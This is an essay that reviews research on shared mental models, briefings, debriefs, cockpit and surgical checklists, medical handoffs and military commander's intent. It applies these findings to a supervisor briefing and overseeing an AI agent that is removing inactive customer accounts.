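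Similar models seem to have helped these pairs by improving what the partners did and said during the mission. A supervisor and an agent exchange far fewer messages during the work. Agreement may matter more directly for them, because the agent acts on its reading of an instruction for a long time before anyone can correct it. The experiment did not test this possibility.

Lim and Klein studied infantry teams that already trained and lived together, each with seven or eight soldiers and a sergeant. The researchers measured the mental models ten weeks after the teams formed. Three weeks later, the teams did six tasks on a jungle course, such as laying an ambush and evacuating injured comrades. Assessors rated how quickly and how well they did each one. The similarity of teammates' models correlated with these ratings at 0.29 for taskwork and 0.21 for teamwork. The models' accuracy correlated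 with the ratings at 0.42 for taskwork and 0.23 for teamwork.

The army had assigned the soldiers to teams at random and given them all the same programme, so it is unlikely that some teams started with much better recruits. But nobody controlled which teams developed similar models, and the three battalions had different commanders, trainers and assessors. The battalion alone accounted for 29% of the variance in the ratings. After allowing for it, similarity and accuracy together accounted for another 19% for taskwork models and 10% for teamwork models. In the taskwork analysis, similarity predicted the ratings more strongly than accuracy did, but the simple correlations showed the reverse, so this study is not a sound basis for concluding that one matters more than the other.

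Lim and Klein expected similarity to help most in teams whose models were also accurate, since a team that agrees on a mistake can work efficiently toward the wrong goal. They found no sign of this. However, such combined effects are hard to detect with 71 teams, and a 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and colleagues found that pairs performed best when they shared high-quality teamwork models. Studies of accuracy alone have also had mixed results. There is therefore less experimental evidence than one might expect that agreeing on a mistake is dangerous.

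### How strong the link is

*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies, covering 3,738 teams. It examined team cognition, which includes shared mental models and transactive memory, in which members hold different knowledge and know who holds what. The estimated correlation between team cognition and performance was 0.38 after correcting for imprecise measurement, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The average before correction was 0.33.

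| What the studies measured | Correlations pooled | Estimated correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Team cognition of any kind | 60 | 0.38 |
| Similarity of members' models | 28 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of members' models | 15 | 0.34 |
| Transactive memory | 26 | 0.44 |

With a correlation of 0.38, most of the variation in performance has other causes. If both measures follow a normal distribution, about 62% of the teams in the better half on cognition would also be in the better half on performance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

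The ranking in the table has not held up well. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork: a continuation* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) added newer studies and confirmed the overall link. In the larger collection, similar or accurate mental models were more closely related to performance than transactive memory was, though transactive memory remained more closely related to how members worked together. These results don't settle whether a supervisor should teach the agent what she knows or only make sure that each knows what the other is good at.

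Members of a close-knit team may agree more and also try harder. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus therefore checked whether cognition helped explain performance beyond cohesion and teamwork behaviour. Those two accounted for 11.6% of the variance in performance, and adding cognition raised the figure to 18.4%. This makes it less likely that cohesion explains the whole link between cognition and performance, but other causes, such as ability, are still possible.

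The correlation was also higher when people judged the team's performance (0.44) than when studies used objective results, such as the number of targets destroyed (0.31). This may be because judges give credit for smooth coordination itself. Lim and Klein's assessors rated quality on a scale that partly measured whether the team took pride in its work. A supervisor could make a similar mistake by judging an agent competent because its plan repeats her own vocabulary.

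The benefits of shared understanding do not seem to be confined to emergencies, which is encouraging for office work. The estimated correlation between similar or accurate models and performance was 0.52 in project teams, such as groups that design products, 0.40 in decision-making teams, and only 0.25 in action teams, such as military crews, where theorists had expected similar models to matter most. The estimate for project teams comes from three studies with 100 teams in all, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.23 to 0.81.

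*Conditioning team cognition*, a later meta-analysis, concludes that team cognition matters most when few other conditions, such as leadership, structure or technology, support good performance. This suggests that a supervisor who delegates to an agent can tolerate a poorer shared understanding if other safeguards are strong. For example, an agent that can only mark accounts as deleted, which anyone can undo with one command, needs less briefing than one that erases them.

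### What happens when teams get a better briefing

A supervisor cannot learn from these correlations whether improving her briefing would help. Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) ran an experiment, reported in *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training for team adaptation*. They formed 237 students into 79 tank platoons of three, which fought in a simple computer simulation. They varied whether a platoon heard a leader's briefing, whether it received training in how members should work together, and whether it fought in a routine or an unfamiliar environment. To measure mental models, they asked the students to describe the sequence of actions that they and each teammate should ideally perform.

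Both the briefings and the training affected these models. Platoons with better models communicated and performed better, and the link was stronger in unfamiliar environments than in routine ones.

The experimenters controlled the briefing, so they could show that it changed the platoons' shared mental models. They did not control the models themselves, and a briefing might also improve performance just by making a platoon more confident or more attentive. The claim that briefings work *through* shared models therefore depends on a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. The experiment also tested the briefing as a whole, so it does not identify which item in the briefing made the difference.

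The finding about unfamiliar environments is probably the most useful one for delegation. When everything goes as expected, the shop's agent can follow the eight steps with little information about the reasons for them. It needs more information when the steps no longer fit, for example when the backup disk is full or a batch includes accounts from a recently acquired company. That is a reason to spend part of a briefing on the goal, the likely surprises and who decides about them, rather than on more detail about the routine steps.

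Teams can also build a common model by planning together. In *Planning, shared mental models, and coordinated performance*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues (1999) found that teams that planned effectively had more closely shared mental models, communicated more efficiently when the workload was high, and coordinated better. One efficient habit is to send a teammate information before she asks for it, which avoids a question and answer when both people are busy.

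This evidence would be stronger if the quality of planning had been randomly assigned, because people who plan carefully may also coordinate well under pressure, whatever they discussed beforehand. But the proposed mechanism makes sense for a supervisor who is busy with other work. If she and the agent agree during planning that it will report doubtful accounts but not every completed batch, it can send her one useful message when it might otherwise have sent twenty-four.

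### Learning a teammate's job

Cross-training teaches team members about one another's jobs so that each can better predict what the others will need. The trainer can explain a teammate's role (positional clarification), let members watch someone perform it (positional modelling), or have them do it themselves for a while (positional rotation).

Several laboratory experiments have found that cross-training benefits teams. *The Impact of Cross-Training on Team Functioning* (1996) randomly assigned 80 male students to training with or without cross-training, and to a high or low workload. Cross-training improved teamwork, communication and performance, but the results did not support the hypothesis that its effect would depend on workload. *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues, 1998) studied 40 three-person teams on a simulated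 radar task and found positional rotation effective.

*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two computer-simulation experiments, with 45 and 49 teams, on how cross-training affects teams. In both, cross-training led members to share more similar models of how the team should interact, and these models seemed to have their effect by improving coordination. *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella) compares clarification and modelling in more and less complex environments, using 135 psychology students in 45 teams of three. This may well be the same experiment as the first of the two above, so counting it as separate support would be unwise.

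As with briefings, the experiments are better evidence that cross-training changes mental models than that the changed models improve performance. Not every experiment finds an improvement. *Cross-training in virtual teams* compared rotation and clarification with training members only in their own roles, and found no effect on team performance. Cross-training affected transactive memory but did not increase members' knowledge of one another's roles. Pryor suggests that the training may have overloaded people with information or been too weak to work.

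A supervisor can easily apply the idea in one direction, by doing some of the agent's work herself. Before delegating the removal of 12,000 accounts, she could process ten by hand with the agent's tools. She would then see the date of the last login next to the date of the last purchase, and might realise that her instruction to remove "inactive" accounts doesn't specify which date counts. The agent can't spend a day serving customers, but it can read how the staff handled doubtful accounts in the past. None of the experiments tested either substitute.

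### Reviewing the work afterwards

Debriefs have more direct evidence behind them than the other practices do, because researchers have often compared performance with and without them. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples, covering 2,136 individuals, teams or other groups. They counted a session as a debrief only if it met four conditions:

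- the participants worked out lessons actively and did not just receive feedback;
- the purpose was to learn, with no punishment or formal appraisal;
- the discussion dealt with specific events;
- the information came from more than one source, such as several team members, an observer or a recording.

To debrief the shop's mistake, the supervisor and the agent might start with one deleted account whose owner had logged in the week before. They would go through the instruction, the query and the database log until they found how the account got onto the list, and then agree on a change for the next run. If the supervisor only typed "next time, keep customers who log in", that would be feedback, which the meta-analysis would not count as a debrief.

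Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as a 25% improvement, which refers to percentile rank rather than the amount of work completed. An average performer who had debriefs would rank at about the 75th percentile of those who had none, 25 percentile points above the median. Without three unusually large results, the effect falls to 0.54 standard deviations.

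The debriefs took about 18 minutes on average, and longer ones had no clear advantage. Participants typically took part in about three. Video and other recordings made little difference, with an effect of 0.66 when debriefs used them and 0.62 when they did not. The average effect was 0.75 with a facilitator and 0.25 without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also recommend matching the debrief to its purpose, so that a team that wants to perform better as a group discusses its teamwork. Debriefs that focused on the team had an effect size of 1.20 when researchers measured team performance and 0.41 when they measured individual performance. Most of this gap comes from the unusually large results, without which the effect on team performance drops to 0.55.

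These gains are large, but debriefs may not have caused all of them. Many of the studies did not assign participants at random, and some compared people only with their own earlier performance, which can improve with practice. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli point out that studies with a separate comparison group found similar effects, which counts against the simplest versions of these objections.

It is also unclear why debriefs work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli mention shared mental models as one possibility, along with better teamwork, greater confidence and clearer goals, and leave the question to later research. If debriefs work mainly by correcting what people believe about the task, an agent that can store the correction might benefit too, but if they work by building confidence or motivation, the equivalent for an agent is unclear.

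### How an agent differs from a teammate

A briefing between people is short because they already share so much knowledge. The soldiers in Lim and Klein's study had lived and trained together for ten weeks when they filled in their questionnaires, yet their mental models overlapped by only about a fifth. The shop's supervisor could probably tell an experienced colleague to "remove the inactive accounts" and be understood, because the colleague would have answered emails from customers who came back after three years for a receipt. An agent was trained on a great deal of text about customer databases, but it has no information about these customers unless somebody tells it or gives it the records. A briefing that works for a colleague may therefore leave out what the agent needs.

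Human teammates also share the consequences of poor performance. Infantry teams that did badly on the jungle course had to train again before another assessment. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found a correlation of 0.37 between team cognition and motivational states such as cohesion, so part of the benefit in human teams may come from people trying harder for one another because they understand one another. An AI agent does not share the consequences in this way, so its supervisor should not count on this part of the benefit.

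When a student in a tank platoon misunderstands the leader, she can ask a question, or her teammates may notice her hesitation. The measured effect of a briefing on people therefore includes misunderstandings they corrected afterward. Language models have tended to ask fewer clarifying questions than people do, and an agent that has misread an instruction may proceed without a noticeable pause. A briefing for an agent therefore needs to end with a test, such as asking the agent what it would do with three awkward accounts.

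Memory is the biggest difference between debriefing people and debriefing agents. People remember what they learned in the last session, and the average study in the meta-analysis gave them about three sessions. An agent may start its next job with no memory of the last one, in which case someone has to write the lesson into instructions that the agent will read, and check on the next run that it has applied them. The supervisor can still learn from the debrief as usual, for instance that she should define "inactive" whenever she uses it.

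Another limitation is that the experiments scored how well the whole team performed. In oversight, the most important outcome is whether a supervisor would notice that her agent was about to make a mistake, such as deleting the wrong accounts. A pair could score well on average even if one partner was poor at catching the other's mistakes.

Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because a supervisor can give two copies of an agent the same job on a test database, brief only one, and compare the lists of accounts they propose to delete. She would need to run each version several times, since the same agent can respond differently to the same instruction, but she would learn how much her briefing changes the result for that task.

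## Field studies of briefings in aviation, surgery and military command

Airlines, hospitals and armies have held briefings for decades. Field studies of these briefings address whether they still help busy people who have done them many times, a question that experiments with students leave open. The studies provide weaker evidence about causes, because a hospital that adopts a checklist often changes other things at the same time, and researchers have seldom been able to assign briefings at random.

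### How airlines came to train crews as teams

On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 noticed a fault in the landing gear while preparing to land at Portland, Oregon. The captain circled for about an hour while the crew worked on it and prepared for an emergency landing. The first officer and the flight engineer both mentioned the fuel, but neither made the captain see how urgent the problem had become. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed about six miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the captain had failed to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to his colleagues' remarks about it. It also found that the other two had either not fully grasped the danger or not managed to convey it.

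The crew had the information they needed to land safely, but it did not change the captain's decision. Ruffell Smith saw milder forms of the same problem in his NASA study, *A Simulator Study of the Interaction of Pilot Workload with Errors, Vigilance, and Decisions* (1979), in which airline crews flew a complete simulated trip with a lighter and a heavier workload. Errors varied widely between crews and rose with the workload. The speed and order of the crews' decisions also varied, and seemed to depend on how well the captain used the people and information available in the cockpit.

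Airlines train pilots to share out the work, brief one another, speak up about doubts and listen when others do. They now call this training crew resource management, or CRM. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a training programme two years later. Salas, Burke and colleagues reviewed 58 evaluations of CRM training in *Team Training in the Skies* (2001). Pilots generally liked the training and learned from it, and many then behaved more as they had been taught, but the reviewers could not establish whether it made flying safer. Major accidents are so rare that an airline would need many years of records to detect an effect, and by then its aircraft and procedures would have changed as well.

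### What pilots brief and how they divide the work

Before take-off, the pilots go through the runway, the route, the first altitude and the speeds at which they will act. They also agree on what they will do if an engine fails before the aircraft is too fast to stop, and what they will do if it fails after that. The briefing for an approach covers the path to the runway, the weather, the lowest altitude to which they may descend without seeing the runway, and the route they will fly if they abandon the landing. Crews try to hold this briefing while cruising, so that they can decide the conditions for abandoning the landing while they have time to think, and only have to recognise them later.

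During the flight, one pilot flies and the other monitors. The monitoring pilot tracks the aircraft's position, speed and systems, as well as the other pilot's actions. In 2003 the US Federal Aviation Administration expanded its guidance on monitoring, and many airlines have since renamed the "pilot not flying" the "monitoring pilot".

The monitoring includes callouts, short statements that the monitoring pilot must make at set points. One is "1,000 feet to go", shortly before the aircraft reaches the altitude at which it should level off. Others concern unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or not yet set up for landing. One airline checked approaches at three heights, called gates. A crew that missed the requirements at 1,500 or 1,000 feet could correct the problem and continue. If the aircraft missed the requirements at 500 feet, the monitoring pilot had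 to call "unstable" and the crew had to break off the landing.

Pilots have usually set the controls from memory before they run a checklist, so the list gives them a second chance to find an omission. On most checklists, the monitoring pilot reads out an item such as "landing gear", and the flying pilot looks at it and gives the set reply, "down, three green", for the three indicator lights.

Preparations, checklists and warnings can all fail on the same flight, as they did on a Helios Airways Boeing 737 in August 2005. Somebody, apparently a mechanic, had left the cabin-pressure control in its manual position. The pilots missed this during their preparations and again during two checklists. They then mistook the cabin-pressure warning for a different one, kept climbing and lost consciousness. All 121 people on board died.

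### How often cockpit checks fail

Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, examined how well these defences work on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from the written procedures, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. Of these, 194 involved checklists, 391 involved monitoring and 314 involved primary procedures, such as setting up systems or planning for bad weather.

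The pilots corrected only 18% of these deviations. The share was 35% for primary procedures, 14% for checklists and 6% for monitoring. When a pilot skipped a required verification, somebody corrected the omission in one of 113 cases. Other researchers have reported higher correction rates, 36% on airline flights and 63% in a simulator, but Berman recorded trivial deviations that others may have ignored.

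Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated from procedure on well under 1% of their opportunities, since one airline's checklists contained 197 challenges and responses and a pilot could depart from the procedure in several ways on each. They followed up 518 deviations on 31 of the flights and found that 89% had no visible consequence. About 9% left the aircraft in a state that the crew had to correct, such as a wrong speed or heading.

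Monitoring failed more seriously on unstabilised approaches. Crews stabilised two of the eleven before the last gate. Of the other nine crews, one broke off the landing as the rules required and eight landed, although the condition for stopping was numerical, written down and known to both pilots. One of those eight aircraft was not stable until 200 feet above the ground, and it touched down too far along the runway. Dismukes and Berman suggest that a monitoring pilot may assume that the flying pilot already knows, may not want to distract someone who is overloaded, or may see that the problem is almost solved. The monitoring pilot did not say on any flight how far the aircraft was from its target, as in "twenty knots fast". The airlines did not require this, but Dismukes and Berman recommend it because the flying pilot can use a specific number to see what to correct, and a junior colleague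 may find it easier to say.

Rank also seems to matter. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the deviations that first officers made while flying, while first officers caught 12.1% of those made by captains. Berman could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or kept quiet about them more often. Either way, a monitor who depends on the other person's goodwill appears to be a weaker safeguard than the procedure is meant to provide.

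Repetition also makes checks less reliable. In 43 cases, a pilot answered a checklist item without looking at it, answered before looking, or declared it set when it was not. In another 17, the monitoring pilot recited the list from memory. Dismukes and Berman point out that a pilot who has found a switch correctly set on hundreds of flights can look straight at it and see it in its usual position even when it is in the wrong one.

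Briefings can become a formality in the same way. On one flight the captain skipped the departure briefing, and when the crew reached the briefing item on the checklist, he asked only whether the first officer had any questions. The first officer said he would like a briefing and gave one himself, and the captain added some relevant information. On another flight, the small engine that supplies power on the ground was out of order, and the crew did not discuss it. At the gate, the captain mistakenly called for one of the main engines to be shut down, and the first officer stopped him. Poor planning for contingencies accounted for 57 of the 314 deviations in primary procedures.

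Pilots on their first day together made 18.6 deviations per flight, against 13.9 for the others. This fits the idea that people who have worked together can predict one another better, although the study did not measure mental models and only 18 flights had first-day pairings. With one observer per flight, nobody could check Berman's notes. Crews may also have been more careful than usual with a stranger behind them, which would make the true rate of deviations higher than he recorded.

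### The surgical checklist

In surgery, the most widely used practice is the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist. The team goes through it in three parts: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The second part includes a short briefing in which team members give their names and roles and confirm the patient, the operation and the site. The surgeon then describes critical steps and expected blood loss, the anaesthetist raises concerns about the patient, and the nurses report equipment problems.

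*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared 3,733 patients before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with 3,955 patients afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Britain's National Health Service started a national programme within weeks.

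A much larger test took place in Ontario, Canada, which from July 2010 required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Nearly all of them introduced one within about two years. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared a three-month period before the introduction with one after it at 101 hospitals. They excluded the three months on either side of the introduction to keep the transition out of the comparison. The hospitals performed 109,341 procedures in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

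| | Haynes and colleagues: before | after | Urbach and colleagues: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, though that does not prove that the checklist had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for deaths runs from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. A 20% reduction would have been worthwhile, since it would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval excludes a reduction close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, and complications hardly changed.

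### Why the two results differ

Differences between the patients explain part of the gap. About 60% of the Ontario procedures were on people who did not stay overnight, and a fifth were eye operations. These patients were less likely to die even without a checklist, so it had less harm to prevent. This does not explain the whole gap, because Urbach and colleagues also found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients, whose risk of death was 4.51% before the checklist and 4.12% after it.

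The hospitals in the earlier study also knew that researchers were testing the checklist, and people often take more care when they know someone is watching. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before. In a trial published in 2015, Haugen and colleagues introduced the checklist at two Norwegian hospitals in one surgical specialty after another, in random order, so that specialties still waiting for it served as the comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The trial is better evidence that the checklist can work than a before-and-after comparison would be, but two hospitals are too few to establish that it usually works.

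How teams used the checklist may also matter. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. Typically a coordinator, often a nurse, records whether the team completed it. Lucian Leape, a Harvard specialist in patient safety, doubted such figures (*Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, The Hospitalist, 2014). In a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations. A record of completion does not show whether the surgeon stopped to listen while a nurse read the checklist out, and the benefit may depend on that. Ontario did not require formal team training, whereas most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with such training or with a much broader set of checks.

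I expect poor use explains much of Ontario's result, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall among the others. But teams are more likely to skip a checklist when a patient is bleeding to death, so the patients with incomplete checklists were probably in more danger from the start. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* also notes that the hospitals in the first study improved their results without following the checklist perfectly, and describes a debate over whether the checklist or a change in culture caused the improvement.

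Supervisors of agents can easily repeat Ontario's mistake. A company may require a plan and an approval before every job, then track the percentage of jobs approved. An agent will produce a plan every time, so that percentage will be close to 100% even if nobody reads the plans.

### Briefings and communication in the operating room

In *Evaluation of a Preoperative Checklist and Team Briefing Among Surgeons, Nurses, and Anesthesiologists to Reduce Failures in Communication* (2008), Lingard and colleagues measured communication failures, which a short briefing can affect more directly than it can affect deaths or complications. Surgical teams in Toronto began to hold checklist-guided briefings of one to four minutes before operations. Observers watched 86 operations before the change and 86 after it. They counted a communication failure when a message came too late, was inaccurate, left an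 issue unresolved or excluded someone who needed to hear it.

The average number of failures per operation fell from 3.95 to 1.31. In 34% of the briefings, the observers also saw a concrete benefit, such as the team discovering a problem, filling a gap in someone's knowledge or changing its plan.

The study used a before-and-after design with no comparison group, and the observers almost certainly knew whether a team had held a briefing. It also did not show that patients did better. Still, the fall is large, and the outcome is the one a briefing should affect first. The 34% figure may also help explain why briefings deteriorate over time. If two out of three have no visible effect, people who hold them every day will be tempted to rush, even though they cannot know beforehand which briefing will matter.

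### Handing over patients with I-PASS

When one doctor goes home and another takes over, the second has to act on the first one's understanding of perhaps twenty patients. This resembles delegation to an agent more closely than an operation does, because the person who knows the background will be absent when the surprises come. I-PASS is a fixed structure for this conversation:

- **I**llness severity: whether the patient is stable, needs watching or is unstable;
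- **P**atient summary: what brought the patient in, what has happened since and the plan;
- **A**ction list: what the incoming doctor has to do, and when;
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency planning: what might happen and how to respond;
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor summarises what she has heard, asks questions and restates the main actions.

Suppose an outgoing doctor is handing over a child with asthma. The doctor might explain that the child is breathing well on an inhaler every four hours, but should move to intensive care if she needs it every two hours. If the incoming doctor restates this as "call intensive care if she gets worse", the outgoing doctor can notice that the two-hour threshold is missing. This restatement, the last step of the handoff, is a back-brief that checks whether the incoming doctor has understood the contingency plan as well as the task.

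*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (2014) is an evaluation of I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in North America. Starmer and colleagues reviewed 10,740 admissions from the six months before the programme and the six months after. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions (23%), and preventable injuries from medical care fell from 4.7 to 3.3 (30%). Handoffs took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

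The I-PASS study also had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme. But injuries that better communication could not have prevented stayed almost constant, at 3.0 per 100 admissions before the programme and 2.8 after. If the patients had been healthier in the second period, or the reviewers less strict, that number should have fallen too. This makes the I-PASS result more convincing than most before-and-after comparisons. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

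Besides the mnemonic, the programme gave doctors workshops, role-playing, a computer course, a written handover document and feedback from senior staff who watched their handovers. Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the receiver's summary and how much from the rest of the programme. The hospitals checked how people performed the handover, whereas reporting in Ontario did not cover how people performed the checklist.

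### Commander's intent and the back-brief

Military orders have to remain useful after the plan fails, because the enemy is trying to wreck it and the person who wrote it may be out of reach. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should produce, so that subordinates can find another way to get there. For the shop's database, the intent might be, "We are moving to a smaller database on Friday and want to carry over only customers who may come back." An agent given that statement would have had some reason to keep the records of customers who still log in.

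The US Army added commander's intent to its main operations manual in 1982, drawing on an older German tradition of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how. Commander's intent is now one of seven principles in the current manual for what the Army calls mission command. The others, as listed in War Room (2025), the Army War College's online journal, are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. So a statement of intent is only one part of an arrangement that also depends on the commander and subordinate knowing and trusting each other.

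Military doctrine provides several ways to check whether subordinates have understood an order. In a confirmation brief, immediately after the commander gives the order, subordinates explain how they understand the intent, their own tasks and how these relate to other units' tasks. They then plan how they will carry out the mission and present their plans in a back-brief. Older Army guidance used "back-brief" for both briefs. In a rehearsal, the leaders walk through the operation together, often on a model of the terrain, and practise the expected actions and some responses to surprises. Crissman, a retired major general, describes intent, confirmation brief and back-brief as linked techniques in *I Don't Know What I've Said Until You Tell Me What You've* (2022).

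A confirmation brief catches a misunderstanding before the subordinate spends a day planning around it. A back-brief comes later and can reveal a misunderstanding that appears only in the details of the plan, such as a query that covers only purchases.

Briefings also carry information from subordinates to commanders. According to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, a confirmation brief helps the commander identify gaps in the plan and differences between the commander's plan and those of subordinates. A list of questions for a *Battalion Commander's Backbrief to Brigade Commander* includes whether the battalion commander agrees with the intelligence officer's analysis of the enemy and, if not, what he or she expects the enemy to do. A supervisor could similarly ask an agent which of her assumptions the database contradicts.

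### What happened when the plan no longer fitted

Whether all this works is an empirical matter, and armies have tested it surprisingly little. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, carried out one of the few direct tests, with four US Army battalions. It went as follows:

1. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above and wrote a battalion order that included a statement of intent.
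2. The four company commanders under each battalion commander wrote their own orders and briefed them back.
3. The researchers wrote two surprises for each battalion. In one, the enemy or the situation blocked a company from completing its task, although it could still serve the battalion's larger goal. In the other, the company succeeded unexpectedly and had to decide what to do next.
4. The battalion commander explained what he would expect each company commander to do.
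5. The company commanders, on video, thought aloud about what they would do.
6. The battalion commander watched the videos and judged whether the responses matched his intent.

Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched in 17 of them, or 53%. When Shattuck and Woods looked at the reasoning, they found that in three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the expected answer by accident. In three more, the response differed substantially from what the battalion commander had described, but the battalion commander accepted it because his subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 of the 32 episodes, or 34%.

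These officers shared a profession, years of training and a formal method for communicating intent, and they had just held a back-brief, yet they still disagreed about most of the surprises. But every company had both the statement of intent and the back-brief, so the study measured how much misunderstanding remained, not how much the two practices had removed. The study also did not establish that the battalion commander's answer was the best one. In the field, a company commander might also have been able to call and ask.

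Three of the six doubtful episodes would have passed a test that compared only the answers, so a supervisor checking an agent should ask for its reason as well. In the other three, a person in authority saw agreement that was not there, even though he had his own answer for comparison. It probably helps to write down the expected answer first and compare the agent's answer with it strictly.

Company commanders who matched the intent first worked out where their own and the enemy's forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed to match the intent generally did not mention it. Some stuck to their assigned task although events elsewhere had made it pointless, and others waited for more information or ordered a move there was no time to make. Shattuck and Woods connect these failures with earlier research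 on nuclear power plants, which found that operators sometimes kept following a rule that no longer fitted and sometimes improvised without the knowledge they needed. Good intent statements are meant to prevent both errors.

A clear statement of intent is hard to write. In an article on the study in Military Review (2000), Shattuck cites a collection of 97 intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words. He also quotes a brigade commander whose long statement consisted mostly of instructions to each unit, which left the units little freedom if those instructions failed. When a battalion commander later asked what mattered most, the brigade commander told him in a few words, and Shattuck considers that answer arguably the clearer statement of intent. Shattuck also reports that company commanders who had served longer under their battalion commander, up to 21 months, did no better at matching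 his intent. Familiarity evidently didn't guarantee a match, though with 16 people the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

Shattuck recommends turning the experiment into training. An officer writes three to five unexpected situations, the commander and subordinates each explain on video what they would do, and they then watch the recordings together to see where their reasoning differed. The shop's supervisor could do something similar before the agent deletes anything. She might ask what it would do if it finished early and found 5,000 duplicate accounts. She wants it to leave those accounts alone, so if it proposes to delete them, she learns that her instructions do not make the limits of its authority clear.

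### Features that recur in the practices that worked

The practices with the best results share several features, but the evidence for each feature is weaker than the evidence for the whole practice, because researchers nearly always tested the features together.

| Feature | Where it appears | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A short exchange at a fixed point, before work that is hard to reverse | Surgical checklist and briefing, approach briefing | Moderate: one randomised trial and several before-and-after studies in surgery, against no clear benefit in Ontario |
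| The receiver restates the task and the plan | I-PASS, confirmation brief, back-brief | Moderate for I-PASS as a whole; no study isolates the restatement |
| Discussion of what could go wrong and how to respond | I-PASS, approach briefing, rehearsal | Moderate as part of I-PASS; Shattuck and Woods show the need for it more than the benefit |
| A named person has to speak up at set points | Monitoring pilot | Weak: good evidence that people often fail to do it, little that a particular remedy works |
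| Someone trains people in the practice and watches how they perform it | I-PASS, surgical team training | Suggestive: present in many successful programmes, but seldom tested separately |

The laboratory experiment with tank platoons lends some further support to discussing what could go wrong.

The fourth row should be treated with caution in any plan to have a person or a second program monitor an agent. A monitor needs a definite point at which to intervene and the authority to do so, but the crews on the eight unstabilised approaches had both and landed anyway. Airlines can at least train first officers to challenge captains and observe whether they do. Anyone relying on a monitor for an agent would have to test it the same way, by arranging a deviation and checking whether the monitor stops the work.

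## Laboratory studies of people supervising earlier machines

Long before language-model agents existed, people supervised autopilots, groups of robots, uncrewed aircraft and programs that recommended decisions. Most of these machines chose from a fixed set of actions, and in some experiments the "AI" followed a script the researchers had written. None could take an instruction in ordinary language, draw up a plan and carry it out in a company's database. The experiments are therefore dated as evidence about machines but more useful as evidence about supervisors, who still have to decide whether to accept a machine's plan and how closely to watch it.

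### Calling a play

Sports teams prepare so that they can delegate quickly. A coach calls the name of a play and each player starts a different job, because they have all learned what the name stands for. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed in 2007 that people could delegate to machines in the same way, and built a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed aircraft. Playbook delegation works roughly like this:

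1. Before any mission, designers write a model of the tasks for the supervisor and the machine to share. It divides each task into smaller ones and includes alternative ways of doing them.
2. The supervisor calls a play, which is a named task in the model.
3. She sets its parameters, such as the place, the deadline and the aircraft to use. She can also fix how the machine does one of the smaller tasks, or rule out a method.
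4. The machine works out whatever she has left open, within those limits.

A supervisor can delegate a whole mission in a few words when she is busy, and specify more when a detail worries her. Miller and Parasuraman call this adaptable automation, unlike adaptive automation, in which the machine changes the division of work. They also replaced the single level of automation used to describe a system with a task-by-task account of who does what and with whose permission. A supervisor decides much the same things when she defines an agent's delegated authority.

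If the shop in the earlier example had had a play called "remove inactive accounts", the play could have had a parameter for what counts as activity, with the options "purchase", "login" and "either". The supervisor would have had to pick one, and 3,000 customers would have kept their accounts, provided the play's designer had thought of logins. A playbook shifts the work of reaching a shared understanding from each job to the writing of the plays, so it suits recurring work but helps little with a job nobody has done before.

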